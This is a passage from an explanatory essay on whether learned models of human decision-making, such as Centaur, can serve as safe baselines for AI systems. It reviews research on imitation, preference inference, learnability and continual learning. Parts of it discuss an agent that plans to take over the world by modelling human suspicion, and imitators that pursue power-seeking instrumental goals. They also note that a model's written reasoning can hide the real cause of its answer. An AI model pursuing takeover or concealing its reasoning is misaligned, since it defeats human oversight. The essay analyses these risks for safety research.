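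Centaur's success with response times is weak evidence about process for a similar reason. People took longer over choices that Centaur predicted with less certainty. Any model that could predict which choices people find difficult would show the same pattern, however it made those predictions.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several decision processes fit a person's choices equally well, picking the simplest is not enough to identify what she wants, which is an important part of her decision process. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

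They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner. The reward function scores each action in each situation, and the planner turns a reward function into a policy, with whatever biases and mistakes the person has. They then suppose that an observer knows the person's policy perfectly and tries to work out the reward function and the planner.

Suppose the clerk wants honest customers to get refunds, and she usually makes the decision that achieves this. Another clerk wants honest customers to lose their money, but is so perverse that she usually makes the decision that defeats her own aim. They make the same decisions. In symbols, p is the first clerk's planner, R is her reward function, and the planner −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

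(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

Other explanations fit just as well. The clerk might want nothing and have a planner that produces her usual policy whatever the reward. Or she might be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what she does, including what look like mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong call explanations like these degenerate.

They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function. Their argument has four steps.

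1. Take the shortest program for any planner and reward function that together produce the clerk's policy.
2. Run the planner on the reward function to get her policy, then add a few instructions that turn the policy into one of the degenerate explanations.
3. The degenerate explanation is therefore at most a few instructions longer than the shortest explanation there is.
4. Reversing the signs of the planner and the reward function also takes only a few instructions, so the true explanation is about as simple as its opposite.

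They also argue, without a proof, that the true explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones. It has to specify the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why seeing an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is very short, but they would already have to know that explanation to do so.

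People infer each other's goals, and their inferences often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as rational, and that these assumptions don't come from observing behaviour.

A designer who only wants to copy the clerk doesn't need to know which of these explanations is right, because they all lead to the same policy in every situation. The difference matters if the system is meant to do better than the clerk by pursuing her goals without her mistakes. A system that maximises R will then do the opposite of one that maximises −R, and the designer can't tell from the clerk's decisions which is right.

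Even a designer who only wants to copy a person's policy has records of it in only some situations. Candidates that fit those records may disagree about other situations, as Ann and Ben do. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, describe a case where researchers knew the true process because they trained models entirely on orbits simulated with Newton's laws. The models predicted the orbits accurately but failed on related physics tasks, which suggests that they hadn't learned the laws, even though the laws are simple.

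### Unhuman behaviour from Centaur

Researchers disagree about what Centaur's accurate predictions show. The Stanford cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack told The New York Times (2025) that the model performs its tasks "in a way that's just like a human subject". In the same article, Olivia Guest of Radboud University called its predictive success "a red herring", because its makers had used no theory of how the mind works.

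Some critics looked for tasks that people cannot do. Most people can repeat only about seven digits after hearing them once, and nobody can press a button within a few milliseconds of seeing a light. Science (2025) reported complaints that Centaur recalls far too many digits and responds with superhuman speed. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) say in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions lead it to "wildly implausible behaviour", because it has none of the basic limits of human cognition.

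A language model doesn't need to hold the digits in memory because it can look back at all the text in its input. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) describe this in *Not Even Wrong* as an almost unlimited working memory. They also point out that Centaur's response times are just more predicted text. Some of its training transcripts record how long a person took to press a key, such as 381 milliseconds, and Centaur learned to produce similar numbers.

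Orr and colleagues add that Centaur and the human participants may not have been doing the same task. In a go/no-go experiment, people watch coloured shapes on a screen and must press a key for one colour but hold back for another, which is hard because they have to respond quickly. Centaur receives a sentence naming the colour and predicts the next words. Nobody has given people the text version to see whether they behave the same way.

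Orr and colleagues object more broadly that a theory of the mind should rule some things out. No serious theory of memory would allow people to remember long lists better than short ones, but they expect that Centaur could learn to predict such data as easily as real data. The evidence on this is mixed. Like people, Centaur was bad at guessing a computer program's moves in economic games, but it predicted the choices of a simple learning program better than Llama did.

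For a baseline agent, how a model reaches its choices matters more than the choices themselves. A model that remembers more than people do could still be a useful stand-in for a clerk on most days. But if people would forget a detail, lose track of a long plan or run out of time, and the model wouldn't, it will overestimate what people can do.

### Predicting choices without the task

A second group of critics, Xie and Zhu (2025), tested what information Centaur needs to predict well. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, they removed the task description but kept the person's earlier choices, and Centaur still beat specialised cognitive models that had information about the task. In other tasks, they removed the earlier choices instead, and Centaur did worse than those models. They conclude that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the sequence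 of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tried three changes on the four tasks where Centaur had done best.

- With no instructions, but with the full record of what happened on each trial, Centaur beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.
- With a false instruction to choose J every time, it also beat them on all four, because it ignored the instruction and went on predicting what the person did.
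- With nothing except the list of choices, it beat them on two of the four.

Centaur did significantly better with the original text than with any of these changes, so it was using some of what they removed.

Liu and Ding take the second result as evidence that Centaur doesn't understand instructions. But the person in the transcript had not been choosing J every time, so a good model of her behaviour should predict that she would continue as before. A fairer test would also give the strange instruction to real participants and check whether Centaur's predictions changed as their behaviour did.

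### Masking what the participants saw

Oh and Gobet removed information more gradually and from many more experiments. They tested eight of their own models, which have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, rather than Centaur itself. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

retained information = (ln k − loss after the change) / (ln k − loss with the full text),

where k is the number of options, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood. A score of 1 means that the change cost nothing, and 0 means that the model did no better than guessing. The table gives averages over 27 experiments. The last column shows what each score would mean for a choice between two options where the full text gives a loss of 0.500 nats.

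| What the model could read | Retained information | Example loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 | 0.531 |
| Sentences with their content masked, such as "some points" for the number of points | −0.12 | 0.716 |
| Past choices only | −0.26 | 0.743 |

In the last two rows, the models also had a minimal statement of the possible responses. Masking what people saw and the feedback they received accounted for 75.7% of the total loss of information, and removing the instructions accounted for 12.5%.

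This is strong evidence that the models don't rely on past choices alone. If they did, masking everything else would have made no difference. Oh and Gobet also explain why Xie and Zhu found otherwise. Past choices are enough in the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu examined, but not in most of the 27 experiments.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret. A model that only lacked information could give every option the same probability and score 0. Scores below 0 mean that the models were confidently wrong. Part of the drop may come from unfamiliar wording, because the models had never trained on sentences with vague phrases in place of numbers.

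In another test, Oh and Gobet shuffled the order of earlier trials, 50 times for each prediction. In one experiment, 768 people picked the odd one out of three objects. Each set of three was unrelated to the last, so shuffling should make no difference, and the trained models' predictions barely changed. In the other experiment, 1,295 people chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Shuffling produced sequences of offers that could never have occurred, and the predictions changed. The models had learned when order matters, though this is only one experiment of each kind.

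Removing the instructions makes a model's predictions only slightly worse, but that is less reassuring for someone using the model as a baseline agent than for a psychologist. In most experiments, the record of earlier trials soon shows how the task works, so a model can manage without instructions. But when a shop lowers its refund limit, the notice is the only sign of the change. The clerk follows it at once, while a model that has learned to rely on the record may keep approving refunds under the old limit.

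### Matching the brain

Binz and colleagues offered a different kind of evidence that Centaur's internal processing resembles people's. They used brain scans of 94 people doing the task with two linked decisions. They recorded the activity of Centaur's artificial neurons as it processed the transcript of each session, then fitted a statistical model to predict each person's brain activity from those recordings. Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did, although Centaur had never been trained on brain data.

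The difference was much smaller in scans of five people reading sentences unrelated to any experiment. Training on human choices raised the correlation with brain activity by an average of 0.007 across the model's layers (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), but the improvement was not statistically significant in any single layer.

Orr and colleagues think these results reflect the demands of the task more than how the mind works. Someone choosing between options has to keep track of which ones have brought rewards, and so does any program that predicts her choices well. If her brain and the program both contain a signal for the last reward, a statistical model can use one to predict the other, even if they calculate the next choice in completely different ways. The link between Centaur and the brain is also less direct because the researchers who compared them fitted a separate statistical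 model for each person and each brain region.

The brain data count against a model that keeps no record of rewards, but they don't distinguish between the many processes that do keep one.

### What a good predictor can still be used for

Oh and Gobet accept that their tests show which information a model uses, but not how it turns that information into a choice. A long table of situations and people's usual responses would also fail if someone masked the situations. Oh and Gobet therefore offer their models as estimates of the noise ceiling in familiar kinds of experiment, not as theories of how people think.

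A model near the noise ceiling can help researchers find where a theory has missed something. The model predicts every choice, so researchers can look for the choices that it predicts well and the theory predicts badly.

Orr and colleagues also see practical uses for Centaur, but recommend limiting it to settings where safety and reliability matter little, or where conditions are stable and the model doesn't have to extrapolate. A baseline for a powerful AI system would be used in almost the opposite conditions.

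### Searching for a readable rule

Binz and colleagues used Centaur in this way to study people's choices between products with expert ratings. They wanted to find a simple rule that predicted those choices as well as Centaur did.

1. They gave the transcripts to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and asked it to explain the participants' choices.
2. One of its explanations was close to Ann's rule: count the positive ratings, then use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned it into a program that gives each choice a probability.
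3. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the program didn't. In all of these, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it, as Ben would.
4. They replaced the strict order of the two steps with a weighted average of both rules.

They scored each version with the Akaike information criterion, which measures how badly a model predicts and adds a penalty for each fitted parameter, so lower scores are better. The first program scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the final program 71.7. The first program had already beaten the three strategies considered in the original study.

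The final rule is easy to understand and fits the choices as well as a network with 70 billion parameters. But this illustrates Anderson's point, because two very different processes explain the same choices equally well. The researchers revised the rule after seeing which choices it got wrong, so its best test would be a new experiment with many of the nine kinds of pair on which Ann and Ben disagree.

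Oh and Gobet describe GeCCo, which automates more of this search by having a language model write cognitive models as computer code, without further training. Its programs matched or beat both Centaur and the best models that psychologists had written by hand. Researchers can read each program's steps and work out what it predicts in a new situation before anyone tests the prediction.

### Networks small enough to read

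Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, used neural networks that were flexible but small enough to examine. A recurrent network carries a few numbers from one trial to the next and updates them after each action and reward. Many of theirs had only one to four of these numbers, while a large language model has many thousands.

They first fitted these networks to individual monkeys, rats and mice choosing between options whose chances of reward changed over time. The networks predicted the animals' choices better than more than 30 standard models, including some that learn from rewards and some that calculate probabilities. Two numbers were enough in the simpler tasks, and four worked best in the hardest. Larger networks did no better.

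For a network with one number and two options, the whole process fits on a graph. The network's current preference is

L = ln(probability of the first option / probability of the second),

and the graph shows how much L changes after each possible combination of choice and reward. Suppose that each time the first option pays off, an animal's preference moves a fifth of the way towards L = 2, which is a probability of 88%. From L = 0 it rises by 0.4, and from L = 1 by 0.2, so the graph is a straight line. If the graph of a fitted network is curved, the animal's rate of learning depends on how strong its preference already is. Ji-An and colleagues found such variable learning rates in their data, along with other patterns that the standard models had missed.

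They also tested the method on simulated animals whose decision rules they knew. The networks predicted the choices as well as the true rules did, and the best network needed the same number of variables as the true rule. This is better evidence of a process match than there is for Centaur, because the method's answer could be checked against a known rule and was correct.

However, a network fitted to one individual began to beat the standard models only after 500 to 3,000 trials. To reduce the data needed, Ji-An and colleagues trained a large network on many individuals, then trained a small one to copy its predictions for a single individual. For one mouse, this cut the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350.

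This made it possible to study people, who had each completed only 150 to 200 trials. In three tasks with 918 to 1,961 participants each, networks with 5 to 20 variables predicted best, but they were harder to interpret than the networks for animals. Networks with two to four variables still beat every standard model with as many variables.

Human memory may be part of the reason. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026) notes that standard models summarise the past in a few running averages, while real behaviour can depend heavily on a single past event. A clerk who once lost her bonus over a forged receipt may treat every receipt differently afterwards. It would be hard to represent many memories like that in a handful of numbers. The decisions in these experiments are also far simpler than hers.

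### Changing a model from the inside

Researchers can also look for the process inside a large model that already predicts well. Serre and Pavlick describe experiments in which researchers change a language model's internal activity and observe its output. When the model is given the word "good", adding a pattern of activity that stands for opposites makes it produce "bad", and adding one that stands for Spanish makes it produce "bueno". The same patterns work in many contexts, which suggests that the model uses them to produce its answers.

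Similar experiments could show how a model of the clerk decides. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity that seems to represent the refund limit. They could alter the pattern to represent $30 instead of $50, without changing the text, and see whether the model now refuses to refund a $40 kettle. If it does, the model's decision depends on a representation of the limit, and is likely to change when the limit changes. If it doesn't, the model may have memorised which claims get refunds.

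This is more reliable than asking the model to explain itself. Shah and colleagues point to evidence that a language model's written reasoning can leave out the real cause of its answer, or justify an answer the model had already reached. People's explanations of their own choices have much the same weakness.

However, an experiment on the model's internal activity reveals only the model's process. To find out whether the clerk works the same way, someone has to change the limit in the shop and see what she does.

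## Arguments over whether human decision-making can be learned at all

Looking for the clerk's way of deciding inside a model makes sense only if training could put something like it there. The usual argument that this is possible starts from the premise that her brain is a physical object. People who make this argument generally assume that a computer with enough time and memory could simulate any physical process as closely as anyone wanted. If so, some program has the same policy as the clerk, including her wavering.

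The universal approximation theorem seems to complete the argument. A policy is a function that takes a description of a situation and returns a probability for each action. By the theorem, if a function is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, and its inputs stay within a bounded region, then some neural network matches it to within any chosen tolerance throughout that region. The network needs only one layer of artificial neurons between input and output, provided the layer is large enough. The clerk's rule jumps at the $50 refund limit, but a network can approximate it everywhere except in a narrow band of prices around the limit.

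### What an existence proof leaves out

The theorem gives no guarantee outside the region, so two networks that make the same decision on every claim up to $1,000 may make different decisions on one for $5,000. It also puts no limit on the size of the network. One simple construction divides each input's range into ten parts and uses a separate group of neurons for each combination of parts, which takes ten groups for one input and 10^20 for twenty. Functions with a simple structure need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a person's policy is one of them, and it gives no method for finding the right network.

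Learning a person's decision rule takes both data and computation, and an engineer can have enough of one without the other. Suppose a clerk decides claims that each consist of twenty yes-or-no facts, which makes about a million possible claims, and always makes the same decision on the same facts. Foster and colleagues proved a bound for behavioural cloning that gives a number of recorded decisions sufficient to keep the clone's expected payoff within 1% of the payoff range below the clerk's, with 95% confidence.

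| What the engineer knows about the clerk's policy | Policies to consider | Recorded decisions that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2^1,048,576 | 580 million |
| A program of at most 1,000 bits computes it | About 10^301 | 560,000 |
| It depends on only three of the twenty facts | About 290,000 | 13,000 |

A large chain of shops might well have 560,000 records. But the bound applies to a learner that finds the best-fitting policy, and no computer could test 10^301 programs one at a time. Training instead uses gradient descent, which starts with one network and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce its errors. This often works well, but nobody has proved that it would find a given person's policy.

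### The argument from intractability

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), the cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They consider treating the mind as a computer useful for building theories, but they reject the claim that engineers could produce such a computation by learning from data. Guest is also the critic who called Centaur's predictive success a red herring.

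They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any machine learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She receives a number K and a way of drawing samples from a distribution D of situations and behaviours. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

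Here s is a situation, n is the length of its description, B is the set of possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in s. If five of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, a program that chooses at random succeeds 5% of the time, and A only has to beat that by a margin of ε(n). The margin can shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr Ingenia's method may also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than that.

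The theorem is that even this problem is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including many scheduling and routing problems that people have failed to solve quickly for decades. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. The theorem's proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which was already known to be intractable.

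1. Suppose that some method solves Dr Ingenia's problem quickly.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies random strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a size limit. Either some efficient program within the limit predicts every label, or no program within the limit does noticeably better than a coin flip. The problem is to tell which.
3. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and run the method on them. Repeat this many times, because the method may often fail.
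4. Test the resulting programs on new strings. If a perfect program exists, at least one of them will almost certainly beat a coin flip by a noticeable margin. If no program within the limit can do so, none of them will.
5. The test solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so the method in step 1 can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys", which give people a distorted picture of their own thinking.

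### Human behaviour is not arbitrary

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objects to step 3. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), he points out that D stands for two different things. It is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Dr Ingenia's problem, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. A method might work well on records of people but fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, and so not solve that problem.

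The proof holds if Dr Ingenia's method has to work for every distribution, but then it shows only that some functions can't be learned efficiently, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. For example, human chess moves have to follow the rules of chess, which excludes most distributions before anyone looks at a game.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would lead to a false conclusion about image recognition. Replacing human-like cognition in the proof with recognising the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, does not change the mathematics. The proof would then imply that no one can train a network to classify those pictures, but engineers did so in 2012.

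Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that their theorem is compatible with AI's apparent successes. One defence against the ImageNet example is that NP-hardness concerns how the computation required grows with the size of a problem. ImageNet is a fixed collection of pictures, while people cope with an unlimited range of situations. This weakens the comparison, but human behaviour would still have structure in longer and more varied situations, and the proof would still need to show that this structure doesn't make the behaviour easier to learn.

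Another possible repair is to argue that if people can carry out any algorithm, records of human behaviour might include examples as hard to learn as those in Perfect-vs-Chance. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, because their working memory is small. They would need pen and paper, and if the records include their written steps, learning may become much easier. If the records leave those steps out, learning may be impossible for uninteresting reasons. For example, no learner could predict the messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but hardly anyone would want a copy of that person to do so. People may also mostly follow algorithms that already exist as computer code, which a learner could find in its training data.

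Any real learning method also has an inductive bias, which is a tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Networks that recognise pictures well, for example, have a structure that suits pictures. Similarly, an engineer who knows that only three facts matter to the clerk has a much easier problem than one who knows nothing. Neerlandistiek (2024), an online journal of Dutch studies, reported on a talk in which van Rooij limited the theorem to the case "without additional assumptions on the class of models". It is still unclear whether anyone can find assumptions that suit human behaviour.

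Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human decision-making can be learned. He accepts that the right inductive bias might never be found, and that a different proof of intractability might succeed, though it would need a precise mathematical definition of "human-like". Trained models already predict people's choices on laboratory tasks far better than chance, which is all that Dr Ingenia's problem requires, but these tasks are a small part of what people do.

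### Whether a dangerous agent would be cheaper

Even if engineers can eventually build copies of people, using them to make AI safer requires a careful team to build them before a careless team builds a dangerous agent. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, argued that the careless team would probably finish first. Michael Cohen, who helped develop the imitator that asks for help, disagreed.

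Dai first argued that few of the systems a search could find would be accurate copies of a person. He expected engineers to create general AI by using an inefficient search, such as gradient descent, to find a more efficient learning system, which would then build its own model of the world, including people. To copy a person, the inefficient search would have to produce the copy directly, which would take more computation and far more records of human behaviour than creating general AI.

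Cohen replied that Dai was comparing a learning system with a finished model. He said the inefficient search could just as well find an efficient general predictor, which would then learn about people from records. He thought a predictor might even be easier to find than an agent, because an intelligent agent needs a predictor anyway.

Dai also argued that a copy has to include a lot of detail irrelevant to its task. A picture on the wall may remind someone of her childhood and change her next decision. A predictor has to model this because nobody knows how to specify which parts of a mind it can safely simplify. An agent pursuing a goal, by contrast, would model people only as closely as the goal required.

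Cohen thought a copy needs to cover only the situations it will meet. A copy that checks videos for anything suspicious doesn't have to work out how the person it copies would run a spy agency. By contrast, an agent planning to take over the world has to consider how people would react to many plans it never carries out. Cohen accepted that a person's quirks would make her harder to copy, but he thought the added difficulty would be small. He expected an inaccurate copy to make most of its errors in the quirks, because a person's task explains most of what she does.

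The training loss may not reflect these priorities. Suppose the clerk, who grants 80% of borderline claims, grants 90% of them when the sun is out and 70% when it isn't, with equal numbers of claims in each case. Learning this pattern lowers a model's negative log-likelihood by about 0.03 nats per claim. Now suppose that one claim in 10,000 comes with a bribe, which she always refuses, and that the model gives her only a 1% chance of refusing. Correcting this much more serious error lowers the loss by less than 0.0005 nats per claim. A model with limited capacity would therefore reduce its loss more by learning the effect of the weather than by learning that she refuses bribes.

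Cohen and Dai came closest to a shared crux when they discussed what taking over the world would require. Cohen thought an agent would need a good model of how people reason strategically and what makes them suspicious. If learning to predict people takes h steps of experience, the agent would need h + d steps to learn how to take over. A copy of a person would then be ready d steps earlier, though Cohen expected d to be much smaller than h. Dai granted the point about strategic reasoning for the sake of argument, but noted that a safe copy also has to model human values accurately, while a dangerous agent only needs to know that people's values differ from its own and that they will probably resist.

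Dai pointed out that programs trained by reinforcement learning had reached human level in multiplayer games before any program trained to imitate human players had. Cohen answered that reinforcement learning programs get a model of the other players with almost no extra work, because their own play serves as the model. The same shortcut wouldn't work for modeling people outside a game.

Later developments don't clearly favour either side. AI companies built their most capable systems by first training a model to predict human text and then training it further to get results. This fits Cohen's view that prediction need not be the harder part. But the predictive models only roughly approximate people, and the further training made them more useful but slightly less humanlike.

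### Why exact copying may take more than human ability

An exact copy of a person would be harder to build than the fairly accurate one that Dai and Cohen had in mind. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it would be easier to build a program that beat Shusaku, a 19th-century master of the board game Go, than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from his. People are much smarter than pocket calculators but can't imitate one without pen and paper. A machine that could pass for a person under any examination would need every ability the person could show as well as its own, so Yudkowsky thinks it would probably be smarter than anyone alive.

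As this argument predicts, chess programs surpassed people before they could imitate them well. Programs had been beating the world's best players for about two decades before Maia, which still matched only about half of people's moves. However, far fewer people had tried to build a program that plays like a person, and the highest match rate any model could reach is unknown.

If Yudkowsky is right, a plan that depends on exact copies of people is circular. Its builders would first need an extremely powerful system they could trust to imitate people faithfully, and if they knew how to make such a system trustworthy, they would have less need for the copies. Christiano, whose plan Yudkowsky was criticising, agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said his approach didn't depend on it.

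In *GPTs are predictors, not imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky returns to the subject and argues that predicting what a writer will write can demand more ability than writing it. For example, someone could multiply two 300-digit primes and write down the product followed by the primes. A computer can do the multiplication in an instant, but a model that has to predict the primes from the product must factorise a 600-digit number, which is beyond any known method on an ordinary computer.

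A copy that only has to produce such text can avoid this difficulty by privately picking the primes first, as the writer did, and then writing their product. Prediction is therefore harder than generation here, and how much this matters depends on how a designer uses the baseline. A copy that acts in a person's place only has to generate actions. A baseline used with a KL penalty has to calculate how likely a person would be to take an action that another system has chosen, and for some actions this could be much harder than generating actions as the person would.

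A rough copy doesn't have to meet most of these demands. A model can give the writer's primes a low probability, do slightly worse on average, and still predict most of what she writes well. The important question is then which errors it makes. Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with a copy known to behave exactly like a slightly less intelligent Christiano, but not at all comfortable with one that merely seems human to a person inspecting it.

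### Copying someone who is still learning

The clerk who has spent a year dealing with fraud will no longer decide as she did when she started, but the discussion so far has treated a person's policy as fixed. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and notes that most current AI systems lack it. A language model can use what it reads during a conversation, but *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* says that everything learned this way "vanishes when the conversation ends".

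The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that imitation can capture what a person is like at one time but not how they learn over weeks and months. A language model might imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics. It can't imitate the learning that happens in between, at least not well enough to follow someone who spends years developing a field that the training data doesn't cover.

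Byrnes illustrates the problem with the example of a program that learns to play the Atari game Breakout. It starts with random moves and improves over a million rounds of updates to its weights (another name for parameters). Suppose an engineer trains a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the program's moves as it learns, and freezes the transformer's weights afterward. Byrnes expects that if the transformer then plays by itself for another ten million moves, it won't discover strategies that its teacher never showed. An ideal learner that considered every possible program would eventually identify the teacher's learning method and could run it. But a transformer can learn only what a transformer with fixed weights can compute, and he thinks that millions of updates to another network's weights are far outside that range.

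One reader of the essay attributed the limit to the transformer's design rather than to imitation. A transformer processes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which can use only the results of earlier ones. However long the input is, a network with 100 layers can carry out only about 100 steps in sequence before it produces a word. Learning is sequential because each update starts from the result of the previous one. A network that carried a large internal state from one step to the next would not have this limit. Byrnes agrees that such a network could imitate another learner in principle, but he doubts that training would ever find a practical one. As a small counterexample, another reader trained a network of this type to imitate a standard method for choosing between slot machines in runs of 50 steps, and it was still learning successfully at step 100.

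A second reply is that language models can write notes. Each word a model writes becomes part of its input, so a long chain of reasoning can contain far more sequential steps than the network has layers. A model that worked out a new idea could write an explanation suited to how it processes text and build on that explanation later.

Byrnes answers with a thought experiment. Suppose a language model's training data contained nothing about linear algebra, and someone gave it several textbooks on the subject as input. A sentence about eigenvectors makes no sense to a reader who doesn't understand matrices, which depend on other unfamiliar ideas. A human student would spend months on the books, and her brain would change as she learned. The model's weights would stay the same, so each time it produced a word it would have to interpret the textbooks and its own notes from scratch, within a fixed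 number of layers. He predicts that it would fail to solve problems that went beyond the books, though nobody has run the experiment.

Notes carry little information compared with a learner's weights. If a model chooses each token from about 100,000 possibilities, the token carries at most 17 bits, so recording the state of a learner with a million 16-bit weights would take nearly a million tokens after every update. Notes can be useful without being that complete, just as a student's notebook is useful without recording the state of her brain. But as Byrnes points out, the notebook would be of little help to someone who hadn't done the learning.

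*Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests training models to take better notes by rewarding notes that improve their performance on later tasks and penalising those that are too long. This might make up for some of the learning that fixed weights prevent, but its author had not tested it.

### Evidence on learning from long inputs

Experiments have shown that models can do some learning without changes to their weights. Byrnes accepts that a transformer can imitate a small number of weight updates while it processes its input. He thinks future models might reproduce what a group of brilliant people could do in a minute, but doubts they could reproduce what the same group could do in a hundred years.

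The most relevant experiments train a network on another program's complete learning history to see whether the network learns how to learn. One of Byrnes's critics cited a graph in which a system called GLA seemed to outperform the program it had learned from. Byrnes pointed out that the graph probably showed only the early part of the teacher's training, so GLA could have been copying strategies that the teacher found later. He compared this to watching a friend take an hour to beat a difficult opponent in a video game, then using the same strategy to win in five minutes. The critic agreed that he had misread the graph. The critic also cited OmniRL, which trains on many artificial tasks and can adapt to new ones, though it doesn't outperform good programs trained specifically for those tasks.

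An imitator that kept improving beyond the records it learned from would count against Byrnes's view. He proposed a version of this test using AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. An engineer would record its progress up to a rating of 2500, about the level of a human grandmaster, and train a transformer on the records. The test is whether the transformer, with its weights fixed, could then keep improving to 3500. Byrnes is confident that it couldn't. The person he was debating agreed about present methods, but expected future imitators to succeed if they could play about as many practice games as AlphaZero.

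Software engineering is a harder case for Byrnes. One reader observed that ten years earlier, the same argument would have seemed to show that no transformer could do eight hours of an expert programmer's work, since the expert learns about unfamiliar code as she goes. Byrnes replied that models do such tasks without learning anything new, by recombining what they know from reading more code than a person could read in a century. He may be right, but his reply makes his position harder to test, because almost any success could be attributed to the training data. It also means a copy might go a long time without needing to learn as people do, if its work stays close to what people have already written about.

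Centaur responded weakly when two slot machines swapped payout rates, which shows that a model can predict a learner's choices without learning the way the learner does. Centaur is an older model, though, so its failure doesn't show what newer models could do.

### Adding the ability to learn

If fixed weights are the obstacle, engineers could let the weights change. In February 2026, Sakana AI described a method in which one network takes a document as input and immediately produces a small adapter for a language model, which stores the document's information in weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that practical methods for updating weights may be closer than most people assume. Byrnes doesn't think storing information this way amounts to building new understanding, but he expects somebody to invent a system that learns continually.

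He argues that such a system would no longer be a pure imitator. If a program learns to play Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts, and then continues to learn by trying to raise its score, it will soon stop being kind to the ghosts. Over time, its behavior will depend more on the learning method and less on the people it originally copied.

Supporters of imitation have suggested imitating the learning method itself. Engineers would train a system that can update its own weights, and adjust how it updates them until it learns from experience as the person does. This requires records of people learning over long periods and a family of learning methods that includes something close to human learning. Byrnes accepts that searching such a family could work in principle, but doubts that engineers can get one without first working out how the brain learns.

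How much this matters for a baseline agent depends on how long the model must go without new records. A shop could retrain its model of the clerk every month on her latest decisions, and the model would follow her learning after a short delay. But she would have to keep working on the same kinds of claim as the system the model is meant to constrain. If that system spent a year on problems no person had worked on, there would be no records of what she would have learned in that time.

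## Whether an imperfect copy of a human is safe to rely on

The shop's model of the clerk will differ from her somewhere, however often the shop retrains it, and some differences matter far more than others. The model can score well on her records and still differ from her in serious ways, so whether it is safe to rely on depends on which errors training tends to produce.

### Planning without human limits

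In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger expects dangerous errors because planning in general may be simpler to describe than human planning. A clerk, for example, looks a few weeks ahead, considers only the options that occur to her, settles for a plan that seems good enough, and rules some actions out altogether. A description of her planning that omits these limits is shorter, so a learner that favours simple explanations might find it before the true one. An AI that planned without these limits would probably have instrumental goals, such as money or control over people, which are useful for almost any other aim.

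Michael Cohen first thought Krueger meant that an AI might plan like a human but towards a slightly wrong goal, and he didn't think that would cause a catastrophe. Krueger answered that he meant superhuman planning, because it probably has a shorter description than human planning.

Cohen replied that ordinary human behaviour would rule out any such description. He imagined a predictor that considers, for every possible goal, the hypothesis that the person is pursuing it with unlimited planning ability. For most goals, such a planner would take over the world or do something equally drastic. The person does not, so the predictor discards all these hypotheses almost immediately. It may keep the hypothesis that the person is a human-like planner with a slightly mistaken goal.

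Evidence can quickly overcome a difference in simplicity. Suppose that leaving out the clerk's limits saves 60 bits, which makes the unlimited planner about 10^18 times as likely as the description with limits before the learner sees any records. Suppose also that the unlimited planner gives each decision she makes a probability of 50%, while the description with limits gives it 80%. Each decision then multiplies the odds in favour of the limits by 1.6. After 100 decisions, the description with limits is more than 200 times as likely as the unlimited planner.

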